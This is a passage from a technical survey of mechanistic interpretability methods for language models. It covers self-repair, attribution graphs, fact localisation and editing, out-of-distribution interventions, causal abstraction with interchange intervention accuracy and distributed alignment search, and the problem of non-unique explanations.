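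Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the same circuit again in 2026, replacing activations with ones from prompts that used unrelated names. Ablating the circuit's 26 heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads help the model when the circuit is intact but push it towards the wrong name when the circuit is ablated, an interaction that scoring each head separately cannot reveal.

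### Self-repair

Before settling on the circuit, Wang and colleagues ablated all the name movers together, expecting the behaviour to collapse. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads, which they called backup name movers, now supplied the name. The researchers suspected that these backups arose from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so might make it able to work without them.

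A year later, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla trained without dropout (*The Hydra Effect*, 2023). They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. On each prompt, they ablated one layer at a time and measured the logit of the model's preferred token.

In this experiment the cause is a change in a component, so the effects need slightly different formulas. Let $z$ be the component's normal output and $z'$ the replacement:

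$$\begin{aligned}
\text{total} &= Y(do(Z := z')) - Y \\
\text{direct} &= Y(do(Z := z',\ \text{all other components} := \text{original values})) - Y
\end{aligned}$$

The total effect includes later layers' responses to the ablation, which the direct effect excludes. To measure the indirect effect, the researcher keeps $Z$ at $z$ and sets the other components to the values they take after the ablation. Apart from the rescaling step, the logits are a sum of the layers' contributions, so the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect if the researcher holds the rescaling fixed.

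McGrath and colleagues found that, for most layers and prompts, the total damage was smaller than the direct damage, even though one would expect the loss of one layer to disrupt others as well. After they ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the preferred token. Some late MLPs, which normally lower that token's logit, lowered it less when the layers promoting it were missing. At middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

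If a layer directly adds 2.0 to the logit of the right answer, and later layers make up 1.4 of this when it is missing, ablating the layer lowers the logit by only 0.6. The model can largely do without the layer as long as later layers can respond, but in an ordinary run the layer still directly contributes the full 2.0. McGrath and colleagues also point out that automated searches, which repeatedly discard the components with the smallest total effects, may discard ones that the intact model relies on.

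GPT-2 has more than one kind of backup head. Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined the four that most resemble name movers. For three of them, ablating the name movers changed the head's effect by at most 0.02, so "backup" describes them poorly. The effect of one of the other backup heads rose from 0.05 to 0.31, as expected of a real backup.

Some apparent repair may also be the normal work of later layers. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared the vectors that adjacent layers add to the residual stream in undamaged runs. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to cancel part of what the previous layer had added. The average cosine similarity was about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated directions and −1 means exactly opposite ones. When they changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed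 roughly in proportion. Ablating the first of two such layers therefore leaves the second with less to cancel, which makes the damage look smaller even though no component has detected a fault. This can't explain the backup heads in GPT-2, however, because the GPT-2 family doesn't show this pattern.

### Attribution graphs

Attention heads and whole MLPs are coarse units, and most of them have no obvious meaning. In 2025 Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced attribution graphs, which trace how interpretable features influence one another on a single prompt. The method starts with a cross-layer transcoder, an auxiliary network that resembles a sparse autoencoder but learns to predict the outputs of the model's MLPs from their inputs. Each feature takes its input at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder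 and keeping the original attention heads gives a replacement model.

The transcoder's predictions are never perfect, so the graph for a given prompt includes error terms, each the difference between an MLP's true output and the transcoder's prediction. With these added, the replacement model reproduces the original run exactly. But error terms have no interpretation, so if much of the influence on an answer flows through them, the graph leaves much of the answer unexplained.

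The researchers also hold the attention patterns and the rescaling factors at the values they had on this prompt. The influence of one feature on another then becomes a sum of simple products:

$$A_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell} z_s \; v_t^{\top} J_\ell \, v_s^{\ell}$$

Here $z_s$ is the activation of the source feature, and $v_s^{\ell}$ is the vector that feature adds at layer $\ell$. The matrix $J_\ell$ carries that vector forward through the attention heads and the residual stream, and $v_t$ is the direction the target feature responds to. If the source has activation 2 and each unit of activation adds 0.3 to the target's input, the edge has weight 0.6.

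This weight is calculated in the replacement model, so it remains a hypothesis about the original. To test an edge, researchers suppress or amplify the source feature in the original model, run the later layers, and check whether the target feature and the answer change as the graph predicts. The prediction can fail because the transcoder describes the MLPs badly, or because the intervention alters attention patterns that the graph holds fixed. Because those patterns are fixed, even a correct graph shows what information a head moved from a position, but not why the head attended there.

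In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues applied the method to a range of behaviours, including how a model adds 36 and 59. They also found that a model can plan upcoming words at a newline token, before it starts the line that contains them. The online platform Neuronpedia now offers interactive versions of the graphs. A full graph still has so many nodes that researchers have to prune it and group features before they can read it, and these choices affect the resulting explanation.

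Some later work does without the replacement model. Barez and colleagues cite a 2026 extension of edge attribution that finds circuits for individual prompts in the original network, and another 2026 project that builds circuits directly from neurons. Working with the original network avoids the transcoder's errors but requires the network's own units to be understandable. However, Patrawala and colleagues argue that one layer may remove a feature found at the layer before it, which gives cross-layer transcoders a theoretical advantage because they span both layers.

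### Where a fact is and where an edit works

If researchers know where a model stores a fact, they should be able to change the fact by editing the weights there. Causal tracing, a form of activation patching, seemed to show the location. Researchers corrupt the prompt's representation of a subject, such as the name of a city, so that the model no longer recalls the fact. They then restore one activation at a time to see which ones bring the answer back. The results suggested that the model stores facts in MLPs in the middle layers.

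*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), by Hase and colleagues, found that causal tracing results did not predict which MLP layer was best to edit when replacing one fact with another. Edits succeeded in layers other than those where tracing indicated the fact was stored. Hase and colleagues also tried variants of the task, such as erasing or amplifying a fact. For one variant, the tracing results were related to editing success, but the choice of layer alone was a far better predictor.

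One reply is that the two experiments measure different things. Tracing identifies activations that restore an existing answer, while editing changes weights so that the model gives a new one. Suppose a model retrieves a baseball player's sport at layer 6. An edit at layer 10 can add a signal for "tennis" to the residual stream that is strong enough to outweigh what layer 6 supplied. The edit works even though layer 10 never stored the fact. By this reasoning, the finding is compatible with the tracing result and refutes only the further assumption that the best place to override a fact is where it normally enters the computation.

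The OR gate suggests another reply to the objection. Causal tracing restores activations, so it finds those that are sufficient to recover the fact when its other sources are corrupted. If a model retrieves the fact in several places, many activations can pass this test, and the test doesn't show which weights an editor would have to change. This weakens the objection to causal tracing as a measurement, but also the case for saying "where the fact is stored", which suggests a single place.

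The replies weaken a common kind of evidence, because many researchers had treated successful editing as confirmation that they had found the right location. If edits also work elsewhere, success provides little confirmation, and a claim about location needs other evidence. For example, removing the component should impair recall of this fact but not of unrelated facts, and the result should hold when the question is reworded.

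### States the model never reaches by itself

Patching combines parts of different runs, and the combination may be unlike anything the model computes on real text. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the natural activations for one class fill a disc of radius $r$. Taking the first coordinate from the point $(r, 0)$ and the second from $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which is about $1.41r$ from the centre and therefore outside the disc. They prove that the same can happen with nearly all other shapes. They also measured such divergence in three common methods, including patching with the average difference between two classes and replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction. Some experiments depart much further from natural activations, multiplying a feature's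 value by as much as 15.

Divergence is harmless to many claims if it doesn't affect the later layers. It is a problem when an intervention produces the expected answer through a mechanism the model never normally uses. Grant and colleagues show how this can happen with a small network that has three hidden units and answers "A" if any of them is active. On natural inputs of class A, only the first or the second unit is ever active. Adding the average difference between A and B to one of the B inputs changes the answer to "A", but only because the third unit switches on, so the result doesn't show how the network normally recognises A.

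These harmful cases were constructed, and Grant and colleagues did not measure how often such cases occur in real language models. The documentation of *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that score answers during training, nevertheless says the work showed that a non-trivial fraction of large patching effects are spurious. The library flags a patched activation if it lies far from the natural ones, and labels it harmful if it also has a sizeable effect on the output. But a patch that acts through the normal mechanism can meet both conditions.

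Grant and colleagues proposed a partial remedy for interventions found by training, which is to add a penalty that keeps the patched activation close to the average of natural activations with the intended value. In a 7-billion-parameter model, a small penalty reduced divergence without making the intervention less accurate. They caution that reducing divergence lowers the risk of hidden routes but doesn't rule them out.

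Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether distance from natural activations reveals which interventions succeed through the wrong mechanism. They planted hidden routes in four language models, including GPT-2 small and Qwen2.5-7B. Without an intervention, the routes are inactive on every test prompt, and switching them off shows exactly which interventions depended on them. They then scored each successful intervention by the distance from the patched activation to its nearest natural neighbour. On a task about "he" and "she", this score was worse than chance at identifying the wrong-mechanism successes in all four models, because these tended to lie closer to natural activations than the other successes.

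Checking neurons further downstream worked better. Liu and Chen kept each later neuron within the range it has in natural runs with the same answer, then measured how much of the effect disappeared. This detected the planted routes well when the routes pushed neurons outside that range, but it was unreliable when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural.

In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their natural range. This is reassuring about ordinary patching in these models, although the check can miss unnatural combinations. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, Liu and Chen trained interventions to change whether the model chose a singular or plural verb, while barring them from the directions most likely to carry that information. About 30% of the successes depended on out-of-range activity. Trained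 interventions are more worrying in general because training rewards the right answer whatever route produces it. In the models with planted routes that drove neurons out of range, between 81% and 100% of trained interventions' successes on the "he" and "she" task came mostly through those routes.

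## When a network carries out a given algorithm

Patching experiments identify the parts of a network that matter for an answer, but a researcher may also want to know what those parts compute. A network that always adds three numbers correctly might add the first two and then the third, or the last two and then the first, or all three in one step. Its answers are the same in each case, so they don't show which procedure it uses. To find out, the researcher can write down a candidate algorithm, change an intermediate value in both the algorithm and the network, and check whether they still give the same answer. Causal abstraction is the theory behind this test.

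### Swapping a partial sum

Suppose the hypothesis is that the network computes $(a + b) + c$. The algorithm stores $S = a + b$ and outputs $S + c$. The test, called an interchange intervention, uses two inputs, here the base 1 + 2 + 3 and the source 4 + 5 + 6:

1. Run the algorithm on the source and record $S = 9$.
2. Run it on the base, where $S$ would normally be 3, but set $S$ to 9. The output changes from 6 to 9 + 3 = 12.
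3. Run the network on the source and save the activation that supposedly holds $S$. Insert it into the network's run on the base and let the later layers recompute.

An output of 12 is evidence that the activation plays the role of $S$. An output of 6 would mean that the swap had no effect, and 15 would suggest that the activation carries the sum of all three numbers. The operation on the network is ordinary activation patching, and Geiger and colleagues propose using the two terms as synonyms. Here, though, the algorithm predicts exactly what the new answer should be.

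One successful swap is weak evidence, especially with these numbers. Each number in the source is 3 larger than its counterpart in the base, so swapping an activation that held $b + c$ would also produce 12, as 1 + 11. With the source 4 + 5 + 9, swapping $a + b$ still gives 12, but swapping $b + c$ gives 1 + 14 = 15. Researchers therefore test many pairs of base and source inputs. The Stanford AI Lab reports that networks with perfect accuracy on a task can still fail some of these swaps, which means they solve the task differently from the proposed algorithm.

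### The exact condition

A claim of causal abstraction involves a network $N$, an algorithm $A$ and an alignment map. The map is an invertible function that rewrites an activation $h$ as a list of blocks, one for each intermediate variable of the algorithm, plus one for everything the algorithm does not use. In the simplest case, each block is a set of neurons.

The researcher also needs a translation $\tau$ from states of the network to states of the algorithm. If the network produces a certain block value on 4 + 5 + 6, $\tau$ maps that value to $S = 9$, because the algorithm computes 9 for that input. Several block values may map to the same number. But if two inputs produce the same block value and the algorithm computes a different $S$ for each, no translation works and the hypothesis is false.

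Write $N_{X \leftarrow s}(b)$ for the network's state on base $b$ after its block for variable $X$ has taken the value it has on source $s$. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, under the chosen map, if

$$\tau\big(N_{X \leftarrow s}(b)\big) = A_{X \leftarrow \tau(s)}\big(\tau(b)\big)$$

for every variable, base and source. In words, swapping in the network and then translating gives the same result as translating first and swapping in the algorithm. The condition also covers swaps of several variables at once, each from its own source. When the base and the source are the same input, the swap changes nothing, and all that remains to check is whether the two normally give the same output. Matching outputs is therefore a small part of what the condition demands.

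Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand that meets the condition exactly. It takes two pairs of shapes and answers "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The algorithm first determines whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. With three possible shapes there are 81 inputs, which give 6,561 swaps for each intermediate variable and 531,441 swaps of both at once. They checked every swap in code, and the network and the algorithm always agreed. Researchers can test only a sample of the possible swaps in a language model.

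The theory originated outside neural network research. *Causal Abstraction in Model Interpretability* (Zhang, 2024), a short survey, traces it to a 2017 framework by Rubenstein and colleagues, whose motivating example was total cholesterol. Some experiments had found that raising total cholesterol increased the risk of heart disease, while others had found that raising it lowered the risk. The total combines two kinds of cholesterol with different effects, so the result of setting it to 200 depends on which kind changes. A variable like this can't belong to a valid abstraction, however natural it seems. The same problem could arise with a variable such as "harmfulness" in a language model.

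### What a score of 0.90 means

Since real networks rarely meet the condition exactly, researchers report the interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA. This is the share of tested swaps after which the network's answer matches the algorithm's:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{\text{swaps with matching answers}}{\text{all swaps tested}}$$

A score of 0.90 means that the network and the algorithm gave the same answer on 90% of the tested swaps. It does not mean that the algorithm explains 90% of the network's computation, because the score compares only final answers. It also does not mean that the algorithm is correct for 90% of inputs, because the score counts pairs of inputs. If the algorithm fitted 95% of inputs perfectly and every swap involving the other 5% failed, the score would be 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90. Failures spread evenly over all inputs could give the same score.

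The score also needs a baseline, because many swaps in a yes-or-no task should leave the answer unchanged. If half of all swaps should, an activation with no effect scores 0.50 in a network that otherwise answers correctly, and a score of 0.90 is only 80% of the way from that baseline to a perfect score. A network's ordinary mistakes usually lower the score, because the algorithm gives the right answer in cases where the network would not.

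Scores for different algorithms are hard to compare if one describes the network's computation in more detail than the other. For example, an algorithm that maps inputs directly to outputs, with no intermediate variables, would score perfectly on any network that always answers correctly, but it would explain nothing about how the network works.

### Looking in rotated directions

To test an algorithm, a researcher has to know which part of the network might hold each variable. Single neurons are often the wrong place to look, because one neuron can take part in representing several concepts. Geiger and colleagues give an example in which two neurons store two yes-or-no values, $x_1$ and $x_2$, in coordinates tilted by 20°:

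$$y_1 = 0.94\,x_1 + 0.34\,x_2, \qquad y_2 = -0.34\,x_1 + 0.94\,x_2$$

The network then answers "yes" if both values are 1. If the base has $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 1$, and the source has $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$, swapping in the source's $x_1$ should make both values 1 and the answer "yes". But copying the first neuron from the source produces the state (0.94, 0.94), and the network answers "no". This state corresponds to $x_1 \approx 0.56$ and $x_2 \approx 1.20$, a combination that no input produces. If the researcher instead undoes the tilt, swaps $x_1$ and restores the tilt, the result is exactly the state the network has when both values are 1.

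Nobody knows the right rotation for a real network in advance. Distributed alignment search, or DAS, learns it by gradient descent. The researcher chooses a layer, a token position, and the number $k$ of directions that the variable may occupy. DAS then looks for a matrix $Q$ whose rows are $k$ perpendicular directions of length 1, and swaps only the part of the activation that lies along them:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{base}} + Q^{\top} Q\,(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})$$

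For each training pair, the algorithm determines the answer that the swap should produce. Training adjusts $Q$ to raise the probability that the network assigns to that answer. The network's weights and the algorithm stay fixed, so DAS cannot train the network to carry out the algorithm. It can only search for directions along which the network already responds as the algorithm predicts. Grant and colleagues point out that the remaining directions serve as the leftover block, which holds activity irrelevant to the algorithm.

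*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), which introduced the method, reports perfect alignments in two experiments. One variable recorded whether two objects were equal, and the other whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "animal". Further analysis showed that the entailment representation could be split into parts that represented the identities of the individual words, while the equality representation could not be split this way. Despite the perfect score, a swap that seemed to transfer a relation between words may therefore have transferred the words themselves.

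### Price tags in Alpaca

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, were the first to apply this approach to a large general-purpose language model. They studied Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA model trained to follow instructions. They asked the model to say yes only if an item's price lay between two given amounts, such as $1.30 and $8.55, and it answered 85% of these questions correctly. They then compared four algorithms that would each solve the task perfectly, using a variant of the method called Boundless DAS, which also learns how many directions a variable needs.

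| Intermediate variables in the algorithm | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Is the price above the lower limit? | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Is it above the lower limit? Is it below the upper limit? | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| The midpoint of the range | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| The range as a single item | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

The first two algorithms scored as high as Alpaca's accuracy allowed, which is good evidence that the model compares the price with each limit. The first scored higher than the second, but that does not make it the better explanation, because it leaves the comparison with the upper limit unexplained. The other two fit worse but still scored above the random baseline. The single-item range scored 0.72, about halfway between the baseline and Alpaca's task accuracy.

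Wu and colleagues then tested whether the alignments held in new settings. They trained a rotation for the first algorithm on prices between $5.49 and $8.49 and tested it, without further training, on prices between $2.51 and $5.51. The score was 0.94 on the old range and 0.95 on the new one. For the second algorithm, adding irrelevant text before the instruction, or asking for "True" and "False" instead of "Yes" and "No", lowered the best score only to 0.83. These checks matter because the rotation has 16.8 million adjustable numbers, so the search can produce false positives. On a LLaMA network with random weights, the search reached 69% at one position, about the score from always giving the most common answer, and that score fell to zero on the same kinds of checks.

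The two-limit algorithm also fitted many of the questions that Alpaca got wrong. On 1,000 such questions the best score was 0.71, and the scores across layers and positions followed much the same pattern as before. Alpaca may have been making the same comparisons in these cases and narrowly missing the right output.

### Predicting mistakes on new kinds of prompt

If an algorithm describes how a network gets its answers right, checking whether the network still follows it should help predict mistakes. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested this idea with Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five tasks. They changed the prompts in ways that should not affect the correct procedure, such as adding typos or replacing dollars with another currency, and tried to predict which of the model's answers would be wrong.

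Their most successful method, counterfactual simulation, uses interchange interventions. In the task about Mary and John, the key variable is whether the correct name comes first or second. The researchers take the activation for this variable from a new prompt, whose names may be in another language, and insert it into several familiar prompts that the model has answered correctly. If the model then consistently picks the name in the expected position, the new prompt has produced a usable value of the variable, so the researchers predict that the model answers the new prompt correctly.

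They scored each method by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. When the names were in another language, the model's accuracy fell from 98% to 83%. Counterfactual simulation scored 0.997 at predicting the mistakes, compared with 0.767 for the best measure based on the model's confidence and 0.607 for a probe on the last token of the prompt. When the currency format changed in the price task, the same three methods scored 0.856, 0.631 and 0.627. Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten kinds of change, and its average score was 13.84% above that of earlier methods.

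These results give a practical reason to care about causal explanations, since one of them worked better than simpler methods on a task. Google DeepMind's team wants interpretability research to pass this kind of test. However, the advantage depends on having a good algorithm. On ordinary questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, the method did slightly worse than the model's confidence. The questions share little beyond their format, so Huang and colleagues could write only a very incomplete algorithm for them. The method also takes a lot of compute, because each prediction requires running the model on many altered prompts.

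Higher alignment scores generally went with better predictions, but this no longer held as IIA approached 1. Some activations in early layers had high IIA but predicted poorly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these variables easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. A variable can therefore have a well-established causal role but be little help in predicting when the model will fail.

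### Sorting inputs by whether the algorithm fits

An intermediate score may mean that the algorithm is roughly right everywhere, or that it is exactly right for some inputs and wrong for others. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) developed a way to distinguish these cases in *Bucketing the Good Apples*. They keep only the inputs that the model answers correctly, find an alignment, and link two inputs if swaps between them succeed in both directions. They then search for a large group in which at least 98% of pairs are linked. Finally, they train a classifier to predict which new inputs belong to the group. This last step is important because an algorithm will always do well on inputs that were selected for its success on them.

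They first tried the method on GPT-2 small, which they had trained to judge statements of the form "(A and B) or C". They used an algorithm whose only variable was the final answer, and aligned it with an activation that came too early to hold that answer. The score was 0.78. Sorting the inputs produced two groups, one in which "A and B" was false and one in which it was true. One would expect this pattern if the activation carried only C. The answer depends only on C when "A and B" is false and is always "true" otherwise, so swaps would fail only between the groups. If A, B and C are independent and each is true half the time, such an activation would score 13/16, or about 0.81, which is close to the measured value.

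Based on this result, Li and colleagues added "A and B" to the algorithm as a separate variable. They repeated the procedure and found that this variable could be divided into A and B. They had recovered the full algorithm starting from the output alone. They also ruled out another formula, "(A or C) and (B or C)", which always gives the same answers.

Two tests on ordinary language models were less conclusive. In the first, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct read ten statements, such as one about John filling a cup with beer, and had to say who filled the cup. The hypothesis was that the model finds the answer by using the relevant statement's position in the list. Only 24% of input pairs were linked. The hypothesis worked well for statements near the beginning or at the end but poorly for those in the middle, a pattern other researchers had already found by hand. A classifier using sparse autoencoder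 features picked out new inputs on which the IIA was 98%.

In the other test, Li and colleagues looked for the part of a Llama-3.1-8B activation that represents the language spoken in a city. The overall score was 14.3%, but swaps among English-speaking cities succeeded about 98% of the time, as did swaps among Spanish-speaking cities. These high figures are weak evidence for the alignment because the correct answer stays the same when both cities share a language, so directions that carried no information about language would pass too. Swaps between cities with different languages are more informative, and those mostly failed.

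### A common language for interpretability

Geiger and colleagues argue that causal abstraction can serve as a theoretical foundation for mechanistic interpretability, the study of networks in terms of the algorithms they implement. Many methods that look unrelated all test whether a network implements some algorithm, but the structure of that algorithm differs between methods.

| Method | Algorithm that it tests |
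|---|---|
| Comparing answers on test prompts | Input → output |
| Mediation analysis | Input → mediator → output |
| Ablation and circuit analysis | Input and an on/off switch → output |
| Distributed alignment search | Any algorithm that the researcher writes down |

This framework makes it easier to see what each method leaves out. For example, an ablation can show that a model needs a concept but not how the model uses it, because the algorithm behind the test has only a switch for removing the concept and no variable for its values. The framework also treats faithfulness as a matter of degree. To measure it, a researcher has to state which interventions count, how to compare the results, and how to combine the comparisons into one number. Two papers that report "faithfulness" may differ on all three.

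Steering fits less neatly, because a steering vector can push an activation in a direction whose value is the same for every input. Swapping that value between inputs would change nothing, so interchange interventions can't detect the direction's effect. Geiger and colleagues can still describe steering in their framework, but only with a different set of interventions.

Zhang's main complaint is that the theory mostly formalises methods that researchers already had. This fairly describes the table above, though DAS and the sorting method grew out of the theory.

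### Where the algorithm comes from

A more serious objection is that causal abstraction can test a hypothesis but doesn't supply one. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls the approach "what-then-where", because researchers first propose an algorithm and then search for it in the network. If all four algorithms that Wu and colleagues proposed had failed, the researchers would have learned little about what Alpaca was doing instead. They acknowledge that they can test only the algorithms they think of, and that a failed search doesn't prove an algorithm is absent, because the network might represent the algorithm's variables in a way that no rotation can isolate.

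Proposing an algorithm to test gets harder as the task gets more complex. People can easily list ways to check whether a price lies in a range, but nobody can write down an algorithm for deciding whether a request is harmful. Researchers who control the training can instead choose an algorithm and train the network to carry it out. The Stanford AI Lab describes a method that does this by training on interchange interventions as well as ordinary data. The method doesn't help with a model that someone else has already trained.

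Muratore and Mathis (2026) point out in *Programmable Semantic Interventions* that existing methods require researchers to write a complete algorithm, even though IIA depends only on the answer the algorithm gives after a swap. In their alternative, researchers instead provide a list of possible answers and a rule for what a swap should do. For example, a multiple-choice question might label its options X, C, P and A, with the second option correct. If the fourth option is correct in the source question, the swap should change the model's answer from C to A. Researchers don't need to know the right answer or how the model finds it, because the method takes its training targets from the model's own probabilities.

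On the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a standard set of tests, this method did about as well as supervised alignment given the same amount of data and training. On science questions, it tracked the model's own answers, including the wrong ones, better than a method trained on the correct answers. That is an advantage when the aim is to explain the model rather than the task.

The method answers only part of the objection. It can locate directions that encode the position of the chosen option, but it does not explain how the model computes that position. The researcher also has to decide which variable to look for. For example, to find the carry in two-digit addition, the researcher lists the sum with the carry and the sum without it, so they must already suspect that the network uses a carry.

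## When several explanations pass the same test

A researcher who suspects that a network uses a carry when it adds can search its activations for a representation of the carry. Suppose the researcher finds one, and swapping it changes the sum exactly as the hypothesis predicts. This supports the hypothesis only if the test would probably have failed in a network that doesn't use a carry. Researchers have found cases where contradictory explanations pass the same test, and cases where a feature passes although the network doesn't use it.

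Statisticians call a parameter identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions together allow only one value. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues call an interpretability explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets a fixed standard of validity. Often the evidence only narrows the options to what Joshi and colleagues call an equivalence class, a set of hypotheses that cannot be distinguished by any available experiment on the model. They compare it to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but can be distinguished with a magnet.

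Three separate problems can arise:

- Several algorithms fit the same network.
- One algorithm fits the same network in several places.
- A feature passes the test although the network never uses it in the way the explanation claims.

When more than one algorithm or location passes the same test, a researcher has to choose among the candidate explanations, some of which may be true together. A false feature that passes is an error even if it is the only candidate.

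### Every explanation of a very small network

Méloux and colleagues worked with networks small enough to search through the candidate explanations systematically. Their main example is a network that computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. One way to compute XOR is "A or B, but not both", and another is "A without B, or B without A". The two methods always give the same answer, but their intermediate steps differ. When both inputs are 1, for example, "A or B" is true, while "A without B" and "B without A" are both false.

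They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. They first searched for circuits by running candidate subnetworks with the rest of the network deleted, and found 85 that still computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, keeping only readings consistent with the neuron's activations. The circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent readings each, 45,543 in total. They also started from two formulas and searched for neurons that could hold the intermediate values. Both formulas reached a perfect IIA, and there were 159 ways to place them in the network.

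As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the count, at least up to four gates. This gives some hope that language models also have fewer explanations because they use the same weights for many tasks. But when the researchers trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

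These counts show that the usual tests do not guarantee a unique explanation, but we can infer little from them about how many other explanations would fit a typical finding about a language model. XOR has only four inputs, which give 16 pairs of base and source, ignoring the noise added in training. A wrong hypothesis can pass 16 swaps much more easily than thousands of swaps between varied prompts. The circuit test was also easy to pass, because it compared only answers. Interventions can sometimes rule out a competing explanation, as Li and colleagues did with a second formula in their logic task.

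### When the alignment map does the work

Distributed alignment search (DAS) allows only rotations as alignment maps, but the definition of causal abstraction permits any invertible function. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this freedom makes the test trivial. With no restriction on the map, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that meets five assumptions:

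1. The possible inputs form a countable set, as finite texts do.
2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer, so the network loses no information about its input.
3. At every layer, there is some activation that would lead to each possible output.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the order in which the algorithm computes them.
5. The network solves the task.

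Most of these assumptions are easy to accept for a language model. Sutter and colleagues show that a transformer with random weights almost surely meets the second, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in theory, because the final matrix may make some tokens impossible to output, but in practice models seem able to output every token.

The addition example from the previous section roughly shows why the result holds. The hypothesis is that the network stores $S = a + b$, the base is 1 + 2 + 3, and the source is 4 + 5 + 6. Since each input has its own activation, an unrestricted map can work like a lookup table that assigns $S = 3$ to one activation and $S = 9$ to the other. After the swap, the blocks contain $S = 9$ and the remaining information from the base. No real input produces this combination, so the inverse of the map can send it to any activation that makes the network output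 12. Because the map itself computes $a + b$, the swap then succeeds even if the network never did.

To test whether such maps can be learned in practice, Sutter and colleagues used a flexible, invertible neural network as the map. They applied it to Pythia models completing sentences like the one about Mary and John. The algorithm had one variable, which recorded whether the first or the second name was repeated. In models with random weights, IIA reached 100% at every size, although these models had learned nothing and so did not meet the fifth assumption. After training, only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters could do the task.

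However, IIA was low when the test sentences used different names from those used to train the map, which suggests that the map had learned facts about particular names. In a separate experiment on a small network, one algorithm stayed near chance even with the flexible map. Sutter and colleagues think the map was too small to find the alignment, so a suitable map may exist even if a search fails to find it.

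Restricting the map to rotations avoids the theorem, but only by assuming that the network stores its variables along straight directions. There is growing evidence that some concepts are not stored this way. Researchers may miss these concepts if they keep the restriction, but may find algorithms that are not there if they drop it. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. In the largest Pythia model, rotations reached nearly perfect IIA only late in training, roughly in step with the model's performance. This makes rotations look like the better choice, but Sutter and colleagues say they cannot justify the intuition formally. A rotation sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even this restricted map may partly learn the task.

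### The subspace illusion

Two years earlier, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, had described how a search over rotations can go wrong. Their example is a network that copies a number $x$ to its output through three hidden units:

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x$$

The first unit contains $x$ but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero. Only the third carries $x$ from input to output.

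If the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, the hidden states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Swapping only the part of the activation along the direction halfway between the first two units changes the base's hidden state to (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 · 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the researcher had found where the network stores its number. But the third unit, which carries the number, still contains 1. The output changed because the swap transferred the difference between the inputs from the disconnected first unit to the dormant second unit, activating it.

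This can happen in many ways in a transformer's MLP layers. In GPT-2 small, each MLP's output matrix turns 3,072 neuron values into 768 numbers, so its null space, the part of the neuron activations that has no effect on later layers, has at least 2,304 dimensions. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for a representation of the repeated name's position in an MLP layer that had seemed unimportant for the task, and in the residual stream nearby. They measured how much each swap reduced the logit difference between the two names. A reduction of 100% would leave the names equally likely on average.

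| What the researchers swapped | Reduction in logit difference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| The direction found in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its null-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its null-space part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Removing the part that cannot influence anything eliminated most of the MLP direction's effect but almost none of the residual-stream direction's. Swapping one direction in the MLP also had a far larger effect than swapping the entire layer. Makelov and colleagues conclude that the MLP direction worked by activating a normally dormant path. They show that some edits to a model's weights can work in the same way, which may explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts in layers where tracing had not located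 them.

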